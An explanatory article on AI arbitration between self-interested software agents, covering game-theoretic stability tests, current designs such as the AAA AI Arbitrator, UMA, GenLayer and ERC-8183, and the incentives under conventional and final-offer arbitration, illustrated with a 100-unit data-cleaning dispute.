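# AI arbitration between competing agents: how it is designed and whether its outcomes are stable

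## What is arbitration between AI agents, and what would a stable outcome be?

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a third party, the adjudicator, decide it. They also agree to be bound by the award, which is the decision on who gets or owes what. Businesses have long used arbitration to settle disputes without going to court. In AI arbitration, the adjudicator is an AI system and the parties are self-interested agents, often AI systems themselves, that buy, sell or bargain for a firm or a person. A few such services already operate. Whether their awards settle disputes for long depends on whether the agents have reason to sign up, argue honestly and pay when they lose.

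Arbitration differs from a lawsuit in that both parties must consent to it. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which runs an arbitration centre, parties can consent by putting an arbitration clause in their contract before any dispute arises or by signing an agreement to submit an existing one. After that, neither can withdraw without the other's agreement. The parties choose the arbitrators and undertake to carry out the decision without delay.

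Negotiation has no third party, and either side can walk away from it. Mediation adds a neutral person who helps the two sides talk. WIPO stresses that this person cannot impose a settlement and that either side may leave at any time before signing one. WIPO's *Guide to Arbitration* accordingly treats mediation as a continuation of direct negotiation, whereas an arbitral tribunal adjudicates the parties' rights. (A mediator of this kind is a non-binding mediator. Game theorists also use the bare word for a third party that acts on behalf of agents who delegate their decisions to it, which is a different device.)

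Litigation also ends in a binding decision, but a court does not need the defendant's consent. Arbitration still depends on national courts, which enforce international awards under the New York Convention. More than 165 states have joined the convention, according to WIPO. Courts may set an award aside only in very limited circumstances.

It is less clear how much of this legal backing applies to software. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for commerce between agents on a blockchain, argues that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and that breach of contract has no consequences for it beyond termination. This is true of the software, but it probably overstates the problem, since the wronged party can usually still sue the firm behind the agent. Showing whose agent did what may be harder. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no technical legal infrastructure yet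 assigns and enforces liability across organisations in real time and at the scale at which agents work. Courts are therefore best seen as a slow and expensive last resort.

### The agents and their principals

An agent's principal is the party it acts for and answers to. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, allows a principal to be a person, a team, an organisation or another automated system with delegated authority. If one company owns both agents in a dispute, it can overrule them. If the agents have independent principals, nobody has authority over both, and *MPAC* lists three options: the principals can reach an agreement, apply an arbitration policy they settled beforehand, or go to an arbiter both accept. *MPAC* also predicts that some agents will have an incentive to misreport the facts.

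The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe agents that search, negotiate and transact in markets on behalf of people. Researchers have begun to build small versions of such markets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, haggle as buyer and seller over the prices of real consumer products. In *Project Deal* (2026), run by the AI company Anthropic, the goods actually changed hands. Anthropic gave 69 employees each an agent built on its Claude models and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week without human intervention. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

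Ordinary commerce lags behind these experiments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of industry representatives for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. When companies let outsiders use their agents, those agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict guardrails. However, consumers had started to use their own agents to access those companies' services.

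### A dispute over 100 units

Suppose a retailer's agent hires a data firm's agent to clean a database of 10,000 customer records for 100 units of money. After delivery, the retailer's agent checks a sample, finds duplicates that the data firm's agent should have removed, and says the work is worth 40. The data firm's agent admits some faults but values the work at 80. Both expect that a court would set the price at 60 and that each side would spend 15 on the case.

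*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a procedure for almost exactly this situation. The seller's agent posts a deposit before it starts work. The buyer's agent can challenge the work within a fixed period by posting a matching deposit. If automatic checks don't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

Game theory addresses whether two self-interested agents would use such a procedure and abide by it, and the dispute is simple enough to illustrate the concepts.

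A payoff is what a party ends up with, in money or in whatever else it values. If the award is 60, the seller's payoff is 60 and the buyer's is the 40 it keeps. (The buyer has the cleaned data whatever the award, so they drop out of the comparison.)

An outside option is what a party expects to get if it refuses arbitration, which here means going to court. The seller would collect 60 and spend 15, leaving 45. The buyer would keep 40 and spend 15, leaving 25. If arbitration costs nothing, any award to the seller between 45 and 75 is therefore better for both than court.

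The University of Chicago's *Game theory key terms* defines a zero-sum game as one in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Setting the award is zero-sum because every unit added to it comes out of the buyer's share. The shares add up to 100 rather than zero, but this doesn't affect the strategy. Choosing between arbitration and court is not zero-sum, because court uses up 30 units that the two sides could share if they chose arbitration.

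A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single party gains by changing its own. Suppose both agents expect an average award of 60, and arbitration goes ahead only if both accept it. Both accepting is a Nash equilibrium, because a seller's agent that alone switched to refusing would drop from 60 to 45, and a buyer's agent from 40 to 25. Both refusing is also a Nash equilibrium, because if the other side refuses, the case goes to court anyway and accepting gains nothing. Two agents can therefore leave a good arbitration scheme unused without either making a mistake.

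Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires each party's plan to remain its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects to reach, which rules out empty threats. Suppose the cleaned data are worth 120 to the buyer, and the seller's agent, before handing them over, threatens to delete them and forgo all payment unless it gets 90. If the buyer's agent believes the threat, its best choice is to pay and come out 30 ahead rather than get nothing, so the seller's agent never has to carry out the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because if the buyer's agent made a final offer of 40, the seller's agent would do better to deliver the data for 40 than to delete them and get nothing. A promise to obey an arbitration award must pass the same test,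 since the agent has to keep it after learning that it has lost.

Private information is anything affecting the payoffs that one party knows and another does not. For example, the seller's agent may know that it skipped the last 2,000 records, which the buyer's sample missed. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) gives the standard model for such cases, the Bayesian game. Agents can also lack information about their own side. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, each agent had a five-minute chat with its person and then predicted which of two books the person would prefer. The predictions were right for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortfall mostly to this lack of information rather than to poor trading.

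A discount factor is the number, usually below 1, by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each period it has to wait. With a factor of 0.9 a month, an award of 60 that arrives in two months is worth 60 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 48.6, today. The closer the factor is to 1, the more future payoffs affect what an agent does now.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known game in the field, two agents can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. Before the dispute, the seller's agent can clean the data properly (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). The buyer's agent can judge the work fairly (cooperate) or invent faults to pay less (defect). Each chooses without knowing what the other has done. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

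| | Buyer's agent cooperates | Buyer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer's agent cooperates, the seller's agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the buyer's agent defects, the seller's agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for the seller's agent whatever the buyer's agent does, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for the buyer's agent. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

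The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs in the table temptation (3), reward (2), punishment (1) and sucker (0). For a single round, only their ranking matters.

Repeating the game can change the result. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the standard argument using grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs above and a discount factor δ, two agents that follow grim trigger each earn 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) today. An agent that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good when δ is ½ or more. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, because defecting is the best reply to an agent that will defect forever, which makes the threat credible.

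In theory, cooperation breaks down when agents know which round is last. According to AGSM's *Strategic Game Theory*, a business-school glossary, agents have no future to protect in the final round, so they defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A one-off data-cleaning job between strangers has only one round, so the same reasoning applies. The glossary adds that people in experiments often cooperate for longer than this theory predicts.

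Arbitration can change the payoffs. If an adjudicator took 2 units from any agent that defected, a lone defector would get 1 instead of 3, and two defectors would each get −1 instead of 1. Each agent would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. This works only if the adjudicator can tell who defected and can collect the fine.

### Five tests of stability

With these concepts "stable" can mean something fairly exact. An outcome of arbitration is stable if it passes five tests.

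1. The agents choose to enter. Each expects at least as much from arbitration as from its outside option.
2. No agent gains by changing its offers or reports while the others keep to theirs. This is the Nash condition, applied to what the agents submit.
3. The loser complies. Obeying must still be the agent's best choice after it has seen the award, as subgame perfection requires.
4. Nobody profits from swaying or buying the adjudicator. If a seller's agent could turn an award of 40 into one of 80 at a cost of 5, it would be 35 better off, and the outcome would fail.
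5. The outcome lasts as agents adapt and form groups. A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only for a party that changes course alone, and sellers' agents that act together might do what none of them could do singly.

An outcome can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the adjudicator will adopt either the buyer's figure of 40 or the seller's figure of 80, and both agents think the two equally likely. If the agents care only about averages, both sign, because the seller's agent expects to receive 60 from arbitration and 45 from court, while the buyer's agent expects to keep 40 from arbitration and 25 from court. The award comes out at 80. The buyer's agent would keep 20 if it paid, but it expects to keep 25 if it waits for the seller to sue, so it ignores the award. Had the award been 40, the seller's agent would have had the same reason to reject it, since it expects 45 from court.

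So the scheme passes the first test but fails the third, and the parties end up in court having saved nothing. Agents that foresee this have no reason to sign, so a failure of compliance can also prevent entry. The calculation assumes that the court hears the dispute afresh. If the court simply enforced the award, the buyer's agent would owe 80 plus the 15 in costs and would do better to pay at once.

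The reverse pattern is just as easy to produce. If a program holds the 100 units and pays out whatever the adjudicator decides, compliance is automatic. But if the adjudicator splits the difference between the two figures, a seller's agent that claims 100 instead of 80 raises the award from 60 to 70. The arrangement then fails the second test, and the buyer's agent has the same motive to understate its figure.

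### Why stable does not mean fair or efficient

None of the five tests checks whether the award is right. Suppose an adjudicator always awards 46 in cases like this one, whatever the quality of the work. The seller's agent accepts because 46 is more than the 45 it would expect from court. The buyer's agent accepts because the buyer gets 29 of the 30 units that the two sides save by staying out of court. If neither side can influence or evade the award, this adjudicator could pass every test, even when an accurate count of the cleaned records would have supported an award of 80.

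Agents may also accept poor terms because their principals cannot tell that the terms are poor. In some runs of its Project Deal market, Anthropic randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold it for $38. Yet participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost the same on a seven-point scale where 4 meant even-handed. The average was 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker model's. This pilot used volunteers from one company and involved no arbitration, so it suggests only that principals' satisfaction is weak evidence that their agents got them a fair result.

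A stable outcome can be inefficient. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable in the Nash sense but inefficient, and so is the equilibrium in which both agents refuse arbitration and spend 30 units in court.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give a starker case, known as the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the agents want almost the same thing. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service's quality is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. At 6 and 6, each gets 8, and dropping to 5 gives 9. The same reasoning applies at every level down to 0, where each agent gets 2 and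 neither can gain by going back up alone. That is the only equilibrium, and standard learning algorithms based only on their own agent's payoff would converge to it.

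## How are automated arbitration systems built today?

Building an arbitration system requires seven choices: how the parties consent, how their terms are recorded, what evidence counts, who decides, which awards the adjudicator may make, whether anyone can appeal, and how the award gets paid. The systems on offer in October 2026 differ on nearly all of these, and in how complete they are. One settles requests routinely, another opened but went months without issuing an award, and others exist mainly as specifications.

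### Consent and the record of terms

An arbitration clause is easier to agree on before a dispute than after one, because neither side yet knows whether it will be the one complaining. Once the retailer's agent has found duplicates in the customer records, whichever side expects to lose has a reason to stall. Waiting lets the parties choose a procedure that suits their dispute, but it can also leave an arbitration system without cases. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that administers private disputes, offers the AI Arbitrator. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), this tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must opt in.

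Software can also give consent. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* cites the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows electronic agents to form contracts with each other even if no person reviewed the terms. If a program holds the money, paying into it can count as consent to its rules.

The parties then need proof of what they agreed. The cheapest option is for each agent to keep its own log, but if the logs conflict, an adjudicator has to guess which one is genuine. A neutral third party can avoid this problem by holding a full copy, but the parties then pay a fee and lose some privacy. As a compromise, the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard that the association and Integra Ledger introduced in June 2026, ties a fingerprint of the terms to the payment and leaves the text with the parties.

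The fingerprint is a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string. Before it commits, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms, computes their hash and compares it with the one the seller quoted. If the two hashes match and the agent pays, the hash is recorded with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the retailer's agent later produces a contract that promises fewer than ten duplicates in the cleaned database, and the data firm's agent produces one without that promise, only the genuine version will yield the recorded hash. Somebody must still have the file, because the text can't be recovered from the hash.

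This settles little beyond which terms applied. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that LCP does not make an agreement enforceable, and its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* makes clear that LCP also does not deal with model mistakes or with whether an agent had authority to sign. In the data-cleaning dispute, LCP could prove what the seller's agent promised, but not whether the agent skipped the last 2,000 records or what a partly finished job is worth.

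The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) doesn't choose an adjudicator either. Its draft *The Standard*, which predates the launch, requires only the web address of the terms. The fields for the hash, dispute procedure and jurisdiction are optional. Two firms could therefore comply with the draft without having agreed on how to settle a dispute.

Sources disagree on whether LCP can stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that never blocks a deal. The association is the better authority on its own standard, and PYMNTS may be describing a control that a company could add to it. Google, IBM and Circle are among the founding contributors, which shows interest in the standard but not how many agents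 use it.

### Evidence, adjudicator and decision rule

A system can confine the adjudicator to written submissions, let it hear witnesses, or have software check the work directly. Written submissions suit a language model because they are easy to process and every reader sees the same file, but they work less well for judging whether somebody is lying. Direct checks would work better in the data-cleaning dispute, because a program can count duplicates in all 10,000 records instead of relying on a sample. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the same draft, suggests using software to compare what was promised with what was delivered, before or around settlement. It recommends this for large numbers of small transactions, where arguing afterwards would cost more than the sums at stake.

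The choice of adjudicator depends partly on the law. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that US courts might not enforce an award under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human signed off on it. A human signature protects against this, but it adds cost and limits how many cases the system can take. An evaluator agent working alone can decide in seconds, but both sides then depend entirely on it.

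A panel of models offers some protection against a single bad judgement. If each of three models is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Models trained on much the same text will probably share some errors, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

Designers must also decide what the adjudicator may award. Conventional arbitration lets it choose any figure, which suits a job that is 60% finished. A yes-or-no decision is easier to automate and to vote on, but it cannot give the seller 60 of the 100 units unless the parties split the job into stages beforehand. The *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* of JAMS, a competitor of the American Arbitration Association, offers two other options for disputes about AI systems, final-offer arbitration and bracketed arbitration. In bracketed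 arbitration, the parties agree in advance on a minimum and a maximum award. A bracket of 50 to 70 would protect both agents from an extreme award while leaving the adjudicator some judgement.

### Appeal and payment

Appeals can correct adjudicators' mistakes, including repeated ones, since a model that misreads one kind of contract may misread it every time. But losers appeal weak cases too. If an appeal costs 10 units and could improve the result by 40, it is worth filing whenever the loser puts its chance of success above one in four. Conventional arbitration usually avoids this by making appeals rare. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules*, a party can appeal only if both sides have agreed to allow it, and only over material and prejudicial errors of law or clearly erroneous findings of fact.

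An arbitration award can be enforced through a court, escrow or the loser's concern for its reputation. A court can reach assets that nobody set aside, but it is slow, and somebody has to identify the firm behind the agent. Escrow pays immediately, but it ties up the buyer's money until the job ends and can pay out only what it holds. Reputation costs almost nothing to use but does little to influence an agent that never expects to trade again. The draft Legal Context Protocol recommends escrow for commitments large enough to justify holding funds, and reputation systems for lasting relationships.

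### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The AI Arbitrator is the closest of these designs to ordinary arbitration. It takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The American Arbitration Association announced it on 17 September in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), and said it had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The tool opened on 3 November, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Some later accounts date the launch to September, when it was only announced.

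Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers both administration and the human arbitrator's fee. The respondent then has ten business days to agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back and has lost little more than some time. A case already covered by an agreement to use the association then moves to its traditional process.

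If the respondent agrees, the claimant submits its argument and evidence, the respondent answers and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days. The model summarises the submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The software also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and a party can object on grounds such as bias. The model then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing it. Afterwards the parties can ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reopen the decision. The winner can ask a federal or state court to enter judgment on the award. Parties that want only advice can agree at the start to a non-binding award.

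It is hard to tell how much the human arbitrator decides. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, while the product's web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, advertises "100% Human Judgment". The two are compatible if the arbitrator studies the file before accepting the draft. But Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the draft. The parties cannot check this themselves because they never see the draft or the model's analysis of the key issues.

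The software requires arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues before moving on to the sums awarded. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 report a fix for a fault that had let them move on early. The notes also list unresolved faults, including one that could, in certain cases, make a page of case highlights wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page without opening the file would start from a serious error.

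The American Arbitration Association claims that the tool cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. These figures seem to come from tests rather than finished cases, because in October 2025, before the launch, the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed nearly the same numbers to "early testing".

The association also told Bloomberg Government that the tool could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. That would be a cut of 50% at the low end of the ranges and 40% at the high end, about double the percentage on its website. The deadlines in the rules allow more time than that. If both sides use every available day and nobody files a counterclaim, the response, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or about nine weeks, not counting the party feedback stage. A case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early.

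The platform has expanded only modestly during 2026. In September 2025 the association promised to add more industries, more types of dispute and higher-value claims the following year, but more than a year later its product page still described two-party, documents-only construction cases. The main addition is the Resolution Simulator, which produces a non-binding decision from one party's submission so that a firm can test its case before filing. According to Mondaq's *Arbitration could AI decide your next dispute*, the simulator covers commercial as well as construction disputes. As of the July release notes, the platform takes only monetary claims and offers no binding arbitration in California, where the state senate had voted in January to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

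The agents in the data-cleaning dispute cannot yet use the AI Arbitrator. Their case is not about construction, and the $2,500 fee makes sense only for claims well above that amount.

### UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA is a blockchain protocol designed on the assumption that most claims are true and that somebody will object to the false ones. It is called an oracle because it supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain, and "optimistic" because it accepts a claim unless someone disputes it. Holders of UMA's token make the final decision in disputes, so this is not AI arbitration in the strict sense. But any program can post or dispute a claim, and designers of agent markets have proposed very similar procedures.

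Someone asserts a fact and posts a bond. Anyone may then challenge the assertion during a set period, which according to UMA is between two hours and two days in current uses. If nobody does, the claim stands. A challenger must also post a bond, and the dispute can then go to a vote. Voters commit to a sealed answer and reveal it later, which stops them from copying one another. Those who vote correctly earn a reward, and those who vote incorrectly or don't vote pay a penalty. Because the vote determines the official answer, "incorrect" in practice means being in the minority. Voters therefore have a reason to predict each other's votes as well as to find the truth, and someone who controls enough voting tokens may be able to swing the result.

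Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle its bets but adds an extra round. According to Polymarket, the bond is typically $750 and an undisputed result takes about two hours. The first challenge only leads to a second proposal, so a single challenge cannot trigger a vote. If someone challenges that proposal too, there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord, then a vote of about 48 hours.

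The size of the bond determines which challenges are worth making. The contract's owner sets the share of the losing bond that goes to the protocol, according to OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm that audited one version of the code. If that share is half and the winner gets the rest, a challenger with no other stake in the result gains half a bond when it wins and loses a whole bond when it loses. It therefore needs to win more than two-thirds of its challenges to make a profit.

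A party to the dispute will accept a lower chance of winning. Suppose the data firm's agent claims its work is worth 80, and a successful challenge would cut the price to 40. With a bond of 10, the retailer's agent stands to gain 45 (the 40 it saves plus half the other side's bond) or lose 10, so challenging pays if its chance of winning exceeds 18%. With a bond of 100, it stands to gain 90 or lose 100, and the threshold rises to 53%. A large bond discourages weak challenges but also keeps out honest agents that cannot raise the money, while a small bond lets almost any agent challenge.

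UMA reports that 99.8% of requests resolve without going to dispute resolution. This is the best evidence that any of these designs works at scale, though it is the protocol's own figure and a percentage rather than a count of cases. Some unchallenged claims may also have gone unchecked. Many of Polymarket's questions concern public events, where errors are easier to spot than in a private database.

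The system is only partly decentralised, because people administer it. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a newer version, the Managed Optimistic Oracle, which connects to Polymarket's contracts. This version keeps the cycle of proposal and dispute but adds a layer of administrative control. One change the auditors reviewed allows a reversible pause before anyone has proposed an answer. In the version OpenZeppelin audited in 2023, a customer could also attach its own contract to set the policy for disputes. Two services that use UMA may therefore give their users rather different procedures.

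### GenLayer and the Internet Court

GenLayer replaces the token-holders with language models. It is a blockchain whose contracts can contain questions of judgement, such as whether a delivered database meets a description written in plain English. Ordinary blockchain contracts can't do this, because every computer on the network must reach exactly the same result, and two language models rarely produce identical text.

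GenLayer addresses the problem by asking validators to agree on the substance of an answer. The network randomly selects a small group of validators, each of which runs a language model. One of them, the leader, proposes an answer, and the others judge whether it is acceptable under an equivalence test that the contract's developer wrote. The test might require the same yes-or-no verdict regardless of the reasoning, or it might accept any price within 5% of the validator's own. If a majority approves, the network provisionally accepts the answer.

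During the appeal period that follows, someone who disagrees can post a bond to have more validators review the question. Further appeals can enlarge the group until it includes the whole network. Most cases should end with the small group, so the expense of a large panel arises mainly in disputes that someone is willing to pay to continue.

The outcome depends as much on the developer's test as on the models. In the data-cleaning dispute, suppose the leader sets the price at 60 and the other four validators would have chosen 55, 58, 62 and 70. Under a 5% margin, only the validators at 58 and 62 would approve, which makes three out of five with the leader. Under a strict 3% margin, neither would approve and the proposal would fail, even though their prices differ from the leader's by only 2.

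The Internet Court standard of July 2026 uses the same two elements, a vote by several language models and a right of appeal. It describes how a dispute should proceed, but its publication is not evidence that agents have brought cases under it.

### Escrow with an evaluator agent

ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is simpler than any of these designs. For each job, a client locks the payment in a contract, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator judges it. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator marks the job complete, and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it or the job expires first.

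Compliance is automatic because the client has already put the money in escrow. But the basic design has no appeal, and it allows only full payment or none. With 100 units in escrow, the data firm's agent would receive all 100 or nothing for work that both sides value between 40 and 80. The arrangement therefore depends entirely on the evaluator's honesty. The client may even act as the evaluator, which leaves the provider little protection if the client invents faults.

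The evaluator can be a single agent or another contract, which might query a panel of models or start a vote before it reports a verdict. ERC-8183 then provides the escrow while another system arbitrates. The standard has no caseload of its own, since any disputes arise in the services that adopt it.

The procedure proposed in *Intelligent AI Delegation* goes further by requiring matching deposits, which put the provider's own money at risk, and it uses a panel as a last resort. Suppose the data firm's agent can save 30 units by skipping records, and the full payment of 100 is in escrow. If being caught costs it only the payment, cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. If it would also lose a deposit of 20, cheating pays only below 25%. The deposit helps, but in this example better checking would help more. The procedure has not yet been used in any cases.

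The table compares the designs. LCP is missing from it because it records terms and leaves all three questions to the parties.

| Design | Who decides | Who can appeal | What enforces the result | Status and volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | A human arbitrator, working from a model's draft | Nobody under the tool's own rules, which allow only clerical corrections | Court judgment | Open since November 2025; no award by March 2026 |
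| UMA, as Polymarket uses it | Nobody if the claim goes unchallenged; otherwise token-holders | Anyone who posts a bond can challenge a proposal; the vote is the last step | Contracts that pay out on the result, and forfeited bonds | Running; 99.8% of requests settle without escalation, by UMA's count |
| GenLayer | A group of validators running language models | Anyone who posts a bond | The blockchain contract, for funds it holds | Protocol built; volume of disputes unclear |
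| Internet Court | Several language models | The standard provides for appeals | Depends on the service that adopts it | Standard of July 2026 |
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator named for the job | Nobody, unless the evaluator is a contract with its own appeals | Escrow | Proposed standard; volume depends on adopters |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Automatic checks, then a panel of experts or AI agents | The client can challenge the work by matching the deposit | Forfeited deposits | Proposal only |

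## Which rule for setting the award brings the parties closer together?

Under conventional arbitration, the adjudicator may choose any figure, so an agent may exaggerate its offer to try to move the award in its favor. Final-offer arbitration requires the adjudicator to adopt one side's offer unchanged. An exaggerated offer will probably lose, so agents have a reason to moderate their offers. In most laboratory comparisons, however, final-offer arbitration has led to fewer voluntary settlements than conventional arbitration.

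Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, measures the gap between the two offers, which should be narrow, and the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to arbitration, which should be wide. A change that improves one can worsen the other.

### The chilling effect

Suppose the adjudicator in the data-cleaning dispute has an ideal award of 60 to the seller, which is what it would choose if it ignored the offers. Suppose also that it compromises by setting the actual award halfway between this ideal and the midpoint of the two offers.

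If the buyer's agent offers 40 and the seller's agent asks for 80, the midpoint and the award are both 60. If the seller's agent asks for 90 instead, the midpoint rises by 5 and the award by 2.5. The buyer's agent can cancel this gain by cutting its offer to 30, but then the seller's agent has the same reason to ask for 100. Researchers call this the chilling effect, because parties that expect a compromise hold back concessions when they negotiate.

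More generally, suppose the adjudicator gives its ideal *c* a weight of *w* and gives the midpoint of the offers *a* and *b* the remaining weight:

award = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × (*a* + *b*)/2

Each unit that the seller's agent adds to its demand raises the award by (1 − *w*)/2, however high the demand already is. Armstrong proves that the offers then diverge without limit, even if both parties strongly dislike risk.

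The exaggerations may not cancel out. If offers must lie between 0 and 100, the agents end up at those limits, the midpoint is 50, and the award is 55 rather than 60. The seller loses 5 only because its agent had less room to exaggerate.

If the adjudicator ignores the parties' offers, they have no incentive to exaggerate them. This may be easier with an AI model than with a person, because software can remove the offers from the file before the model reads it. But the model could still guess what each side wants from an invoice or a repair estimate in the evidence.

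Human arbitrators seem to fall in between. Bazerman and Farber's *Arbitrator Decision Making* found that offers influence conventional awards, but that arbitrators give them less weight when they are far apart. Suppose the weight on the midpoint drops from 50% when the offers are 40 apart to 30% when they are 60 apart. If the buyer offers 40, raising the demand from 80 to 100 would then add 3 to the award, instead of the 5 it would add if the weight stayed at 50%. If the weight reached zero at a gap of 90, raising the demand to 130 would add nothing. So the chilling effect is probably weaker in practice than the simple formula implies.

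An award near the midpoint also doesn't prove that the arbitrator split the difference. As Dickinson (2004) notes in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, the parties may have placed their offers on either side of the award they expected.

### Why final offers don't meet

Carl Stevens, a labour-relations scholar, proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 as a remedy for the chilling effect. Major League Baseball has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s. The United States has also used it since 2022 for disputes over out-of-network medical bills, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024).

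Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, analysed final-offer arbitration as a game and found that a gap normally remains between the two offers. Supporters had originally argued that the fear of losing outright would push the offers together.

The derivation is short. Let *a* be the buyer's offer, *b* the seller's higher offer and *m* their midpoint. The adjudicator picks whichever offer is closer to its ideal, so the seller wins if the ideal is above *m*. Neither agent knows the ideal, but both know how likely each value is. Write F(*m*) for the probability that the ideal is below *m*, and f(*m*) for the probability density at *m*, which measures how thickly the possible ideals cluster there. The average award is then:

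*a* × F(*m*) + *b* × (1 − F(*m*))

Suppose the seller's agent raises its offer by one small unit. It gains that unit whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F(*m*). But the midpoint also moves up by half a unit, which lowers its chance of winning by f(*m*)/2, and each lost win costs it the whole gap, *b* − *a*. The seller's agent has no reason to move when the gain equals the loss:

1 − F(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) × f(*m*)/2

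The same reasoning for the buyer's agent, which wins with probability F(*m*), gives:

F(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) × f(*m*)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(*m*) must equal 1 − F(*m*), and both must be ½. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the possible ideals. Putting ½ back into either equation gives the gap:

*b* − *a* = 1 / f(median)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gap between the equilibrium offers is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the ideal has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the offers are about 47.5 and 72.5.

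Neither agent can do better by changing only its own offer. If the seller's agent raised its offer to 80, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 35% and the average award would fall from 60 to 59. Cutting its offer to 65 would raise its chance of winning to 65% but lower the average award to 58.8.

The formula works best when the possible ideals cluster around one central value. Suppose a model would award about 40 on one reading of an ambiguous contract and about 80 on the other, but almost never 60. The density at the median is then close to zero, so the formula gives a very large gap between the offers. Offers that far apart would not be an equilibrium, because either agent could win nearly every case by switching to a moderate offer.

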